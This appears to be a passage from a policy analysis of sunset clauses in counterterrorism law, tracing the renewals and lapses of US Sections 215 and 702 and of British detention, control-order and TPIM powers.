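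The president's authorizations for the program lasted 30 to 45 days, the court's orders lasted about 90 days, and from 2006 the collection also depended on a statute with a sunset clause. Officials, judges and legislators approved every renewal until the program became public. Frequent review did not help the court much, because its information came from the agency it was reviewing. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers discovered that an NSA system was automatically checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard. By then the court had renewed the program about ten times based on inaccurate descriptions. The NSA blamed a misunderstanding, and its director admitted that no one person had fully understood the system's technical design. The oversight board found no sign of bad faith.

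Legislators knew less about the program than the judges did. Lynch, who spent ten years on the staff of the House subcommittee responsible for these laws, describes much of the oversight as classified briefings and reports for the committees, which do little to inform other members. So some legislators knew about the program, but many probably did not. The lawyer Stewart Baker, quoted in Law360's *NSA Data Collection Ruling To Fuel Congressional Action* (2015), said that not every member of Congress understood how the government was applying Section 215 when Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011. According to The Week, Congressman James Sensenbrenner later denounced the program as going far beyond what Congress had meant to authorize.

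Congress had set up an independent agency, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, to check whether counterterrorism measures leave enough protection for liberty. The board might have told Congress more, but it had no members from the end of January 2008 until August 2012, and four of the nine renewals fell in that period. Its chairman took office on May 29, 2013. A week later, *The Guardian* made the phone program public in the first story based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

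Most participants in these renewals did not know what they were reviewing, so they learned nothing from the process, unlike those in the worked example's review.

### What the oversight board found

The board began its study within weeks, at the request of the president and senators from both parties. Its members received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the Justice Department, watched a demonstration at the NSA, and read the secret court's opinions and reports by inspectors general. They also questioned former judges of the FISA court, phone and technology companies, and critics of the program, including at two public sessions. They let the intelligence agencies check the facts in their analysis of the program's effectiveness, but did not show them the conclusions.

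In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the program had "shown minimal value". The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the board thought the FBI might have found anyway. The records had been useful mainly for providing further leads on people investigators already suspected, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and for showing that certain foreign plots had no American connection.

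This evidence is stronger than most safeguards against catastrophe produce, because the phone program was supposed to generate leads, which would be recorded in case files. The program was also secret, so it could hardly have prevented attacks by deterrence. The cases the agencies showed the board were weak, even though the agencies had every reason to present their best ones.

The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program. It reasoned that bulk records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that calling them all "relevant" made the word meaningless. The board rejected the argument that Congress had approved the program by extending the law. It counted two extensions during the program, but the public laws show four between 2009 and 2011, so it may have counted the shorter extensions as part of the longer ones. Two of the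 board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, added separate statements.

The board found no evidence that anyone had used the records to harass or blackmail people. It was still worried, because holding the calling history of the whole nation gives a government a new kind of power over its citizens, however it currently uses the records. Journalists' sources and members of controversial groups might stop making calls if they knew about the collection. Given these risks, the board wanted strong proof that the program worked.

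### Berman's paradox

Gersen expected a sunset clause to let legislators decide again once they were calmer and better informed. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argued that in counterterrorism such clauses do the opposite of what their supporters intend.

When the government proposes a severe law after an attack, legislators who worry about civil liberties ask for an end date. Once they have it, they vote for a law that they might otherwise have weakened or opposed. They expect the crisis atmosphere to pass before the law expires, so that Congress can then correct any excess. Berman thinks they overestimate how much the world will have changed by then and underestimate the president, who dominates counterterrorism policy and usually wants to keep the power. The review therefore ends in renewal. This result is worse than if nobody had offered an end date,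 because the sunset helped a severe law to pass and did nothing to remove it.

The first half of this argument depends on whether sunsets change votes. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, replies that Berman has mistaken correlation for cause. Frightened legislators overreact, and some of them add a sunset because they suspect they are overreacting. They also overreact without one, as when Congress authorized military force after the September 11 attacks and set no end date.

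That example proves that overreach can happen without a sunset, but a sunset may still add to it. Armey's estimate is more direct evidence because it concerns the vote at issue, and it supports Berman. But Armey favored the clause and had reason to stress its importance, and nobody can say whether the House would have rejected the Patriot Act without it or passed it by a smaller margin. At most, the evidence shows that the sunset made a broad law easier to pass.

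The record up to 2013 counts heavily against the second half of the argument. Congress made fourteen provisions permanent at the first opportunity. It extended Section 215 four times, without changing its text, while the government was using it for bulk collection. Some of the fourteen provisions may have deserved to be permanent, so their number alone doesn't prove that the review failed. The phone program is a better test, because the oversight board later showed that the program had achieved little.

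Lauenroth nonetheless thinks that a sunset weakens the president's position. The president can veto the repeal of a permanent power, and Congress then needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. To keep a power that is about to expire, the president has to win a majority in each house, and so has to explain what the power is for. Section 215 had a sunset from the beginning, so on paper the president had to do this. But the president could win those majorities without explaining the power fully as long as few people knew what to ask.

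### The informed vote of 2015

By the next deadline, June 1, 2015, the program was public knowledge. On May 7, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that Section 215 did not authorize it. Courts often presume that a legislature that re-enacts a law accepts the government's existing interpretation of it. Kris (2015), in *On the Second Circuit's Section 215 Decision*, reads the ruling as refusing to presume this about earlier renewals, when the public did not know of the interpretation. Baker pointed out that if Congress now renewed Section 215 unchanged, the government would have a good argument that legislators had knowingly approved bulk collection. Such a renewal could have given the program the legal basis it had lacked.

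The Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, opposed reform. In May fewer than half the senators supported a two-month extension of the existing law. A reform bill called the USA FREEDOM Act got 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favored letting the powers lapse. Section 215 then expired. On June 2 the Senate passed the reform bill over McConnell's objections, and Obama signed it the same day (Wilkinson, 2015, *Let a little sunshine in*).

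Section 215 would expire unless Congress renewed it, so senators who blocked the reform stood to lose the power altogether. Within days, enough of them dropped their opposition for the reform to pass. Had the section been permanent, the 57 senators who wanted reform would have lost and the program would have continued.

The new law required the government to limit each request by a specific term, such as a person, an account or a device, and banned requests limited only by region or phone company. In a terrorism case, investigators could still obtain the records of a suspect's contacts and of those contacts' contacts, but all other records would stay with the phone companies. A member of Obama's review group on intelligence, writing for the privacy association IAPP, called the law the biggest pro-privacy change in American intelligence law since 1978.

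In this case a sunset had helped correct an excessive policy, although Berman had argued that sunsets do not do so. On the day the bill passed, the law professor David Cole argued in Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* that accountability had required both the expiry date and Snowden's disclosures. Congress had renewed Section 215 seven times since 2001 and reined it in only after the disclosures.

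Lynch dislikes sunsets but reaches a similar view of the deadline. She argues that Congress can amend a law whenever it chooses, and that late renewals waste legislators' time and force agencies to prepare to shut down programs that may be running again the next day. Yet she concedes that sunsets "force Congress to legislate" and make members learn about programs they otherwise hear little about. Two years passed between the first disclosure and the reform, and she thinks that without the deadline the argument would have continued for longer and Congress might have left the program intact.

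The expiry date probably mattered, as Cole and Lynch believed, because the courts might not have ended the program without Congress. Judge Sack, concurring in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, noted that the ruling rested on a statute, so Congress could in effect overrule it. The ruling also did not stop the collection. The reform law gave the NSA a 180-day transition period, and in October the same court declined to halt bulk collection during it, as Jurecic (2015) reported in *CA2 Denies Injunctive Relief in ACLU v. Clapper*.

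Cole's condition is hard to meet. The public learned the facts because a contractor broke the law, twelve years after the collection began, and a legislature cannot write such a leak into a review clause. It could, however, require what the oversight board proposed, which was that Congress debate the purpose and framework of any domestic intelligence program in public, even if some hearings had to be secret. The board also said that the government should not base a lasting program on a reading of a law that ordinary readers would not find in its text. If officials had followed that rule in 2006, legislators could have voted on bulk collection without learning which numbers the NSA was searching for.

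### The narrower program and the lapse of 2020

The reform left a smaller phone-records program in place, and that program went badly. The NSA received more than 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 report. The trade publication FCW reports that the 2018 records came from 11 targets, or about 39 million records per target. The program no longer collected records in bulk, but it still covered more than 19 million phone numbers in 2018.

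In June 2018 the NSA announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, and it deleted three years of data. The errors recurred despite the agency's efforts to fix them. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board put the cost of running the program for three years at over $100 million. The board began its second review while the program was still running. By the time the board finished, the NSA had suspended the program and decommissioned the equipment that gathered the records, according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*.

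This was a real rollback, since the NSA removed both data and machinery, but it happened while the law was still in force. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the agency to consider whether the program was worth defending, though technical failure and cost would have been reason enough. Meanwhile, the Trump administration asked Congress to make the legal power permanent, even though leaders of both parties wanted to abolish it. This seems to fit Berman's expectation that the executive will try to keep a power, even though the NSA had stopped using this one.

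The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regarded the 2015 reform as a mistake for a related reason. Congress renewed a version of the phone program even though the oversight board had already told it that the program was a failure. On this view, the review led to four more years of a policy that should have ended. Berman's paradox still holds in a weaker form, in which trimming an unneeded measure after a review helps it last. However, the smaller program was much less intrusive than the one it replaced, and it eventually ended.

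Section 215 lapsed without Congress quite deciding that it should. In late 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), Congress extended the three remaining provisions to March 15, 2020. On March 11 the House passed a bill that would have renewed them, abolished the phone-records power and barred the use of Section 215 to obtain location data from mobile phones. The Senate did not act in time, as the COVID-19 pandemic displaced other business, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Why Congress should not wait to enact FISA reform*. The Senate passed its own version in May and the House asked for negotiations on June 1, but nothing more happened. A year later the provisions had still not been renewed.

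Each house had voted to keep some form of these powers, but they lapsed because the House and Senate never agreed on a text. If the country needed them, this was the kind of failure q represents, the lapse of a needed measure. The defunct phone program had little to do with the lapse, since both the House bill and the leaders of both parties would have abolished that program anyway. The roving-wiretap and lone-wolf provisions had much more support, but they expired along with it because all three shared one deadline. In 2015, by contrast, the shared deadline had helped the reformers, because opponents of reform did not want to lose the other two powers.

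After the lapse, the law on business records returned to its wording of October 25, 2001, which covered four kinds of company. Under a savings clause, however, the expired provisions still applied to investigations that had begun before the deadline and to offenses committed before it. Michael Davidson, formerly the top lawyer on the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had pointed this out before the 2015 deadline. Lawfare's *On the Oddity of the Patriot Act Sunset Provisions* reports his view that the court could keep issuing Section 215 orders indefinitely for any older investigation that remained open. Because the FBI maintains investigations of entire terrorist groups that can stay open for decades, the Cato Institute predicted a "lengthy afterlife" for the section. The Obama administration had promised not to use the clause to continue bulk collection, but the Cato Institute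 warned that the public would have little hope of finding out how anyone used it unless the secret court became more open.

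## The US foreign-intelligence law that expired in June 2026

Congress let Section 702 of FISA expire at midnight on Friday, June 12, 2026, six years after Section 215 lapsed. Section 702 authorizes intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, and officials value it far more than Section 215. The agencies went on collecting after it expired because a savings clause keeps a court's approval valid until the approval itself runs out, which will happen in March 2027.

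### Foreign targets and Americans' messages

Under the original FISA, an agency that wants to wiretap someone must show the FISA court probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 dropped this requirement for foreigners outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the court instead approves the program as a whole. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a certification with procedures for choosing targets, handling information about Americans, and searching the collected data. The court checks these procedures against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It can order corrections or approve the certification for up to a year.

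The government then sends directives to phone, email and cloud companies, which must hand over the targets' messages. No judge reviews the choice of a particular target, and companies that refuse face heavy fines, as Fortune (2026) notes. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary of official documents by the news site anoni.net.

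Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but when a target emails or phones someone in the United States, they also collect that person's side of the exchange. FBI staff can later search without a warrant through the stored messages for an American's name or email address. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) describes improper FBI searches for information about the racial justice protests of 2020, the Capitol riot of January 2021, and state and federal politicians.

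Critics want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for information about Americans. Officials reply that a warrant is legally unnecessary and would be too cumbersome. In February 2025, in *Hasbajrami*, a federal district court became the first to hold that such searches require a warrant. The case was on appeal as of March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Renewals from 2008 to 2024

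Section 702 grew out of a surveillance program that President George W. Bush began without the court's approval. Congress first authorized the program in the Protect America Act of 2007, which expired in February 2008. Section 702 replaced that act in July 2008, giving the program a lasting legal framework but still with an expiration date.

| Enacted | Expiry date | What reformers won or lost |
|---|---|---|
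| July 2008 | December 31, 2012 | Won yearly court review; lost a fight to deny phone companies immunity for their earlier help |
| December 2012 | December 31, 2017 | Lost a proposal to make agencies estimate how many Americans' messages they collect |
| December 2017 | January 19, 2018 | Nothing; a short extension inside a spending bill |
| January 2018 | December 31, 2023 | Won a court-order rule for a few FBI criminal cases; lost a general warrant rule |
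| December 2023 | April 19, 2024 | Nothing; a short extension inside the defense bill |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | Won tighter FBI approval rules; lost a general warrant rule on a tied House vote |

The 2012 renewal came six months before the Snowden disclosures, and Congress changed only the expiration date. Once the public knew more, support for the warrant rule grew, and in 2024 it failed in the House by a single vote. Reformers also won a shorter term that year. *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) reports that earlier renewals were much longer and that House Speaker Mike Johnson cut the term to two years.

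In a fact sheet, Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than 50 reforms in the 2024 law. But Goitein (2026), a surveillance expert at the Brennan Center, testified that it also allowed the government to compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organizations. In *FISA Section 702*, the privacy group EPIC criticizes congressional leaders for pushing the law through when three stronger reform bills, all of which EPIC had endorsed, were available.

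The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. They then rose by about a third, to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office called a slight increase. Goitein warns that the real number may be much higher because the FBI does not track all its searches. Still, the fall is large, and the FBI had begun to tighten its approval procedures before Congress wrote them into law, with good reason to do so because a renewal vote was approaching. A sunset can thus change an agency's behavior without ending its power, a benefit that Berman's paradox leaves out.

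### The failed renewals of 2026

The Trump administration wanted Congress to renew Section 702 without changes. Trump had earlier urged legislators to "KILL FISA" (Silverio, 2026, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*), but as president he tried to keep the power, as Berman would expect.

House leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal. On April 17, three days before the deadline, Congress extended the law to April 30, as Kim and Ferris reported for CNN. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The bill also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital dollar. Conservatives had demanded that ban for months, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had already ruled it out. The Senate ignored the bill and passed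 another short extension the next day, to June 12. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the House accepted it by 261 votes to 111.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant rule, obtained a concession for this second extension. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) describes it as a guarantee that the government would release a secret FISA court opinion within 15 days. But the letter Wyden read into the record contained only a request that the executive branch do so. The Congressional Research Service found no published order as of June 22, and anoni.net still listed it as unpublished on December 4. Most legislators therefore had to judge the program without the court's latest findings. Legislators' lack of information had undermined the Section 215 renewals too, and was more severe then.

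In the spring, negotiators from both parties worked on a longer renewal with reforms. News From The States reports that the talks stopped when Trump chose Bill Pulte to run the intelligence director's office temporarily. Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, had helped start mortgage-fraud investigations of people Trump considered adversaries. Himes told Connecticut Public (2026) that he would not extend Section 702 "to a period of time where he could abuse it".

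Trump then nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, but on June 11 the House rejected another extension. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, by Silverio's count. House Democratic leaders objected to Pulte and to the lack of reforms, but their *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin* (Jeffries, Clark and colleagues, 2026) called Section 702 "a critical foreign intelligence authority". EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) noted that the House did not expect to vote again until June 23. The law expired on the night of June 12.

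Few of the people who let the law lapse thought the country could do without it. The law seems to have been needed, and it lapsed partly because its deadline gave politicians leverage on other issues. Conservatives used the deadline to seek a ban on digital currency, and Democrats used it to oppose an appointment.

### How collection outlived the statute

The savings clause works in this order:

1. In March 2026, while Section 702 was in force, the FISA court approved a certification for one year. The order is secret, but lawmakers and congressional aides have described it.
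2. The government relied on that certification to direct companies to hand over messages.
3. On June 12 the sunset clause repealed Title VII of FISA, the part that contains Section 702.
4. A transition provision, first written in 2008, kept every existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until its own expiry date.
5. Title VII still governs those documents. The court can supervise and enforce them, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits.
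6. The certification runs out on March 17, 2027, by the Brennan Center's calculation. Unless Congress has acted by then, the program loses its legal basis.

After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause, as the original FISA requires. Many of the roughly 350,000 targets would probably not meet that standard, and the agencies could hardly prepare so many applications. The attorney general could still approve some surveillance without the court, but mainly of communication lines that only foreign powers use.

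The March approval came about five weeks before the original deadline of April 20. Collection could therefore have continued for almost eleven months past that deadline even if Congress had passed no extension, and the two extensions it did pass did not lengthen the certification. Demand Progress' *Memo* (2026), sent to congressional offices, states: "The deadline is real for the statute. It is not real for the program." Demand Progress is an advocacy group that wants a warrant rule.

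The same clause undercut Himes's reason for voting no. The certification already covered the weeks when Pulte might run the intelligence director's office, so letting the statute lapse did not take the program away from him.

A savings clause of this kind lowers q, because a legislature that lets a needed measure lapse by accident has months to repair the mistake. It also delays the end of an unneeded measure, but by at most a year. Section 215's clause was much worse in this respect because it had no such limit. An agency can still get nearly the full year each time by renewing its certification shortly before a sunset.

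### Whether companies could refuse

Michael Mukasey and Jamil Jaffer argued in Roll Call's *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (2026), the day before the lapse, that the clause would not work in practice. They recall the expiry of the Protect America Act in February 2008, when Mukasey was attorney general. Existing directives remained valid then too, but some companies became unsure of their legal position, cooperated less and balked at new targets. The gap lasted until Congress passed Section 702 months later. Glenn Gerstell, once the NSA's top lawyer, was less certain, telling Fortune that some companies might insist on a court order but that nobody knew whether they would sue or delay.

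The law gives companies little room to do either. The FISA court ruled in 2008 that directives issued under the Protect America Act remained in effect after the act expired, and that the court could still force a company to comply. A higher court upheld the order without addressing that point. The Congressional Research Service's account suggests that the current clause is more explicit than the one in 2008 because it states that companies keep their protection from lawsuits. Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, a law firm's advice to communications companies, also concludes that directives last as long as the court's order.

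The Brennan Center calls the threat that companies will refuse to comply "a red herring". Goitein told Michigan Public (2026) that the court has 30 days to resolve a challenge and would probably need less, since it has reviewed the statute before. A company that refused would risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

Mukasey and Jaffer accept that the government might well win in court, but they worry about the delay, because an agency may have only days to learn of a plot. This is a fair objection to relying on the clause for a new and urgent target, but a weak argument that the whole program would stop at the deadline, as some supporters of renewal suggested. If a company did resist, the public might not find out for months, because the court's orders are classified when it issues them.

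### The security case against a lapse

The government credits Section 702 with helping to disrupt terrorist plots, trace ransomware attacks and find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, whom the United States killed in a 2022 drone strike. It says the program contributes to about 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), warned that losing the program would "increase risk to the Joint Force". In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that further delay endangered people at home and troops abroad.

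These claims are more credible than the ones officials made for bulk phone records, since leading opponents of the June extension also consider the program important. But the 60 percent figure measures only how often analysts use the material. It doesn't show how much they would fail to learn without it, and neither do the months since June, because collection never stopped.

Mukasey and Jaffer also argue that a lapse could weaken privacy protections, even though some people support it on privacy grounds. Title VII also requires the government to get a court order before targeting Americans abroad. Those orders last only 90 days, and the government cannot renew them after the lapse. The likely replacement is the pre-2008 system, in which the attorney general's approval was enough. Agencies could also shift their work on foreigners to Executive Order 12333, which covers collection overseas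 and does not involve the FISA court.

Six days before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. If a sunset ends a statute but the president can still conduct similar surveillance without it, the statute's safeguards can disappear while much of the surveillance continues. Counting expired laws therefore overstates r, the chance that an unneeded measure actually ends.

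### The deadline as leverage

Civil-liberties groups answer that without the deadline Congress would never vote on a warrant rule. The government opposes the rule, and a president can veto a bill that imposes it. Congressional leaders have also repeatedly tried to pass renewals without allowing amendments, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*. Reformers can overcome these obstacles only by attaching their demands to something the government needs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further and argued in June that Congress should let Section 702 lapse if it would not add a warrant rule.

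Mukasey and Jaffer describe the same mechanism as hostage-taking, and blame Congress for creating it by repeatedly attaching sunsets to a vital power. The events of 2026 support them insofar as the hostage-takers wanted things other than better surveillance law. However, the renewals of 2018 and 2024 added limits on the FBI that the agencies' supporters probably would not have accepted without a deadline. The groups slightly exaggerate if they treat the deadline as their only leverage, since *Hasbajrami* could produce a warrant rule through the courts, although that route is slow and a higher court may reverse the ruling.

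The savings clause reduces both the danger of letting the law expire and the leverage that expiry creates. Because the government can keep collecting until March, it has little reason to make concessions in June. The pressure will return as the certification nears its end, when a different Congress will be in office.

### Renewal through the defense bill

Democrats won the House and Senate in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, still wants the outgoing Congress to renew the law because, he said, "a very different 702" would emerge in early 2027 (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also wants a renewal this year. Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close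 to achieving them (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed this bill every year for decades, so legislators call it "must-pass". A committee from both houses writes the final text, which each house must then accept or reject whole, so a member who objects to renewal without a warrant rule would have to vote against the entire defense bill.

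Congress used this method in December 2023, when it put a four-month extension in the annual defense bill. Thirty-five senators supported Rand Paul's attempt to stop the extension, but only 13 voted against the bill itself, according to The Record's *Section 702 extension inches closer after Senate approves temporary renewal*. At least 22 senators therefore objected to the extension and then voted for the bill containing it. The House passed the same text by 310 to 118 less than a day later, according to Reason's *Congress Renews Warrantless Digital Spying Program*. Congress had formally met its deadline and renewed the power by large majorities, but the votes are weak evidence of what members thought of the surveillance.

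That extension did limited harm to the review because it lasted only until April 2024, when the House voted separately on the warrant rule. A renewal of several years would do more harm. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a November 12 letter in which 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill. The groups want an open debate on a warrant rule and on the government's purchases of personal data from commercial brokers, which also need no warrant.

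As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the defense bill, and on December 4 the law remained lapsed. If the bill renews it for several years, the deadline will be gone before the new majority can use it as leverage. If it does not, the Congress that meets in January will have about ten weeks before the certification expires.

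## Detention and control of terrorism suspects in Britain, Canada and Australia

Since 2001 British ministers have held three successive powers to imprison or restrict terrorism suspects whom no court has convicted. Parliament had to renew each power periodically and never refused. The first, indefinite detention, ended after a court ruled against it. Control orders followed, and a new government replaced them with terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs), which are still in force. Canada, however, let two counterterrorism powers expire in 2007. Australia repeatedly extended a detention power that its intelligence agency had never used.

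### How a British renewal works

Most British sunset clauses in this field end a power on a set date unless Parliament renews it. The home secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, proposes a renewal order, and both houses must approve it, as the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* explains. Members can accept or reject the order but cannot amend it, so they cannot rewrite a power's limits the way Congress did with Section 215 in 2015. By convention the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, does not defeat such orders, so a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually count on renewal.

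The practice goes back to laws on the conflict in Northern Ireland. Blackbourn's *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties* describes the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, which Parliament passed after pub bombings in Guildford and Birmingham. The Act allowed police to hold suspects for seven days without charge, and it had a six-month sunset so that Parliament could reconsider it more calmly. Parliament kept renewing and re-enacting it until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it. France later moved emergency powers into ordinary law too.

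| Power | What ministers could do | Renewal rule | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite detention (2001) | Imprison foreign suspects without trial | Lapsed after 15 months unless renewed, then yearly; final end in November 2006 | Court ruling of December 2004 |
| Control orders (2005) | Impose curfews, relocation and other limits on any suspect | Yearly | A new government replaced them in 2011 |
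| TPIMs (2011) | Impose similar but milder limits; Parliament restored relocation in 2015 | Every five years | Still in force after renewals in 2016, 2021 and 2026 |

### The court ruling that ended detention without trial

The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act of December 2001 let the home secretary imprison foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charging them. The government wanted the power for people it could not prosecute and could not deport, often because they might face torture in their own countries.

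Parliament renewed the power in 2003 and 2004. Between the two votes, a cross-party committee required by the Act called on the government to replace the power urgently. The government did so only after it lost in court.

On December 16, 2004, the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one against the government's detention of foreign terrorism suspects. To detain them, Britain had suspended the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention allows this in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency but objected that the detention power covered only foreigners. The government believed that some British citizens were just as dangerous and was managing them without imprisoning them, so it could hardly show that it had to imprison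 the foreigners. A foreign detainee could also go free by leaving for any country that would accept him, which made little sense if he was too dangerous to release.

The judges canceled the suspension and declared that the detention power breached the Convention. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the ruling did not immediately free the detainees. But the power was due to expire in mid-March 2005, and to keep it ministers would have had to ask Parliament to renew it despite the ruling from the country's highest court. They replaced it instead. They did so because of the ruling, though the expiry date made them act sooner. Without the ruling, Parliament would probably have renewed the power again, as it had nine months earlier.

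The judges asked whether the government's treatment of foreigners was consistent with its treatment of citizens, which they could answer largely from public facts. They did not have to assess how great the danger was, as legislators struggle to do at a renewal. Legislators could also have asked about consistency in 2003 and 2004, but a legislature, unlike a court, does not have to hear the argument through and give reasons for its decision.

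### Control orders

The Prevention of Terrorism Act of March 2005 replaced detention with control orders. The home secretary could impose a curfew and an electronic tag on a suspect, limit visitors, phone calls and internet use, and make the suspect move to another town. Several detainees were put under control orders as soon as they were released.

The government answered the discrimination complaint by allowing the orders to be used against British citizens too. The ruling ended the worst treatment, but it also led to a law that let ministers restrict many more people. This risk arises whenever a court objects that a measure is unequal, because a government can remove the inequality by applying the measure to more people.

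Courts later narrowed the orders. In 2007 the Law Lords ruled that an 18-hour daily curfew amounted to unlawful detention, and in 2009 they ruled that suspects must be told enough of the case against them to answer it. Parliament still approved the renewal every year. The House of Lords came closest to refusing. Motions there to disapprove the renewal lost by 135 votes to 48 in 2009 and by 57 to 49 in 2010, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016).

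A change of government did more to end control orders than any of these votes. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that took office in 2010 had promised to reverse what it called the erosion of civil liberties. Terrorism in Britain had also declined. Blackbourn notes that the only person killed by international terrorism there since the London bombings of 2005 was an attacker. Theresa May, the new home secretary, began a review of the most controversial powers, and Parliament renewed control orders for a last short period during the review. TPIMs replaced them in December 2011.

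### What replaced control orders

Under the new law, ministers could no longer force a suspect to move, and they could require only an overnight stay at home, not a long curfew. A notice to an individual could last no more than two years without new evidence. Blackbourn calls the new regime "only slightly less stringent".

In exchange, the government asked for less frequent review. Control orders had needed Parliament's approval every year, whereas the TPIM law ran for five years. Ministers gave the mildness of the new measures as a main reason for the change. In 2015, after the rise of Islamic State, Parliament restored ministers' power to relocate suspects but kept the five-year term. In 2021 it raised the maximum length of a notice from two years to five. Parliament thus strengthened the measures twice without restoring annual review. A law could prevent this by requiring any amendment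 that strengthens a temporary power to bring forward that power's next expiry date.

Other new powers had no expiry date. A 2015 law lets the home secretary temporarily keep British citizens out of the country if they are suspected of involvement in terrorism abroad. Blackbourn points out that Parliament is not scheduled to reconsider the law.

### A power that ministers allowed to lapse

The same government let another power lapse. The Terrorism Act 2006 allowed the police to hold a terrorism suspect for up to 28 days before charging or releasing them, but the limit would return to 14 days unless Parliament renewed the longer period each year. In July 2010 May said that she would prefer 14 days, but asked for one more renewal, of six months, to avoid prejudging her review. In January 2011 she did not seek another renewal, and the limit fell to 14 days. Parliament later removed the 28-day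 provision from the law.

This was a real rollback, and it was easy because the police had no database or special equipment to dismantle. But it happened because the minister chose it. A British sunset clause of this kind makes it very easy for a government to drop a power it no longer wants, but only slightly harder to keep one it still wants. The chance that an unneeded measure ends (r in the worked example) therefore depends mostly on who is home secretary.

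In case it was wrong, May's department also published a draft bill that would bring back 28-day detention in an emergency. While Parliament was considering the TPIM law, the government published another draft, the *Enhanced Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Bill*, which would allow stricter limits on suspects if Parliament approved it. Legislators could examine the text before a crisis instead of during one. Keeping a bill in reserve raises *a* in the worked example, the chance that a government can still adopt a safeguard once it knows the danger is real, so giving up the safeguard is less risky.

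But later ministers did not have to use the drafts. In 2015, when they wanted to restore relocation, they added it to the ordinary TPIM regime, where it is available at all times, instead of enacting the emergency version.

### How closely Parliament looked

Only four members spoke in the 2003 House of Lords debate on whether to continue imprisoning foreigners without trial, including the minister proposing the renewal. Thirteen of more than 600 MPs attended the 2006 Commons debate on the first renewal of control orders. Commons debates on such renewals usually have a 90-minute limit, and PSA Parliaments observes that members spend much of that time complaining that it is too short.

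The TPIM renewal of 2016 got even less attention. A small Commons committee considered it for 32 minutes on October 26. An hour and a half before the meeting, the government had published the number of notices in force, but the opposition members seem not to have seen the figure. Richard Arkless, a Scottish National Party MP, said he had expected to hear how well the measures had worked over five years but had heard nothing about it. The Labour speaker announced her party's support in her first sentence. The full House of Commons approved the order without debate on October 31. In the Lords, three members discussed it for 17 minutes.

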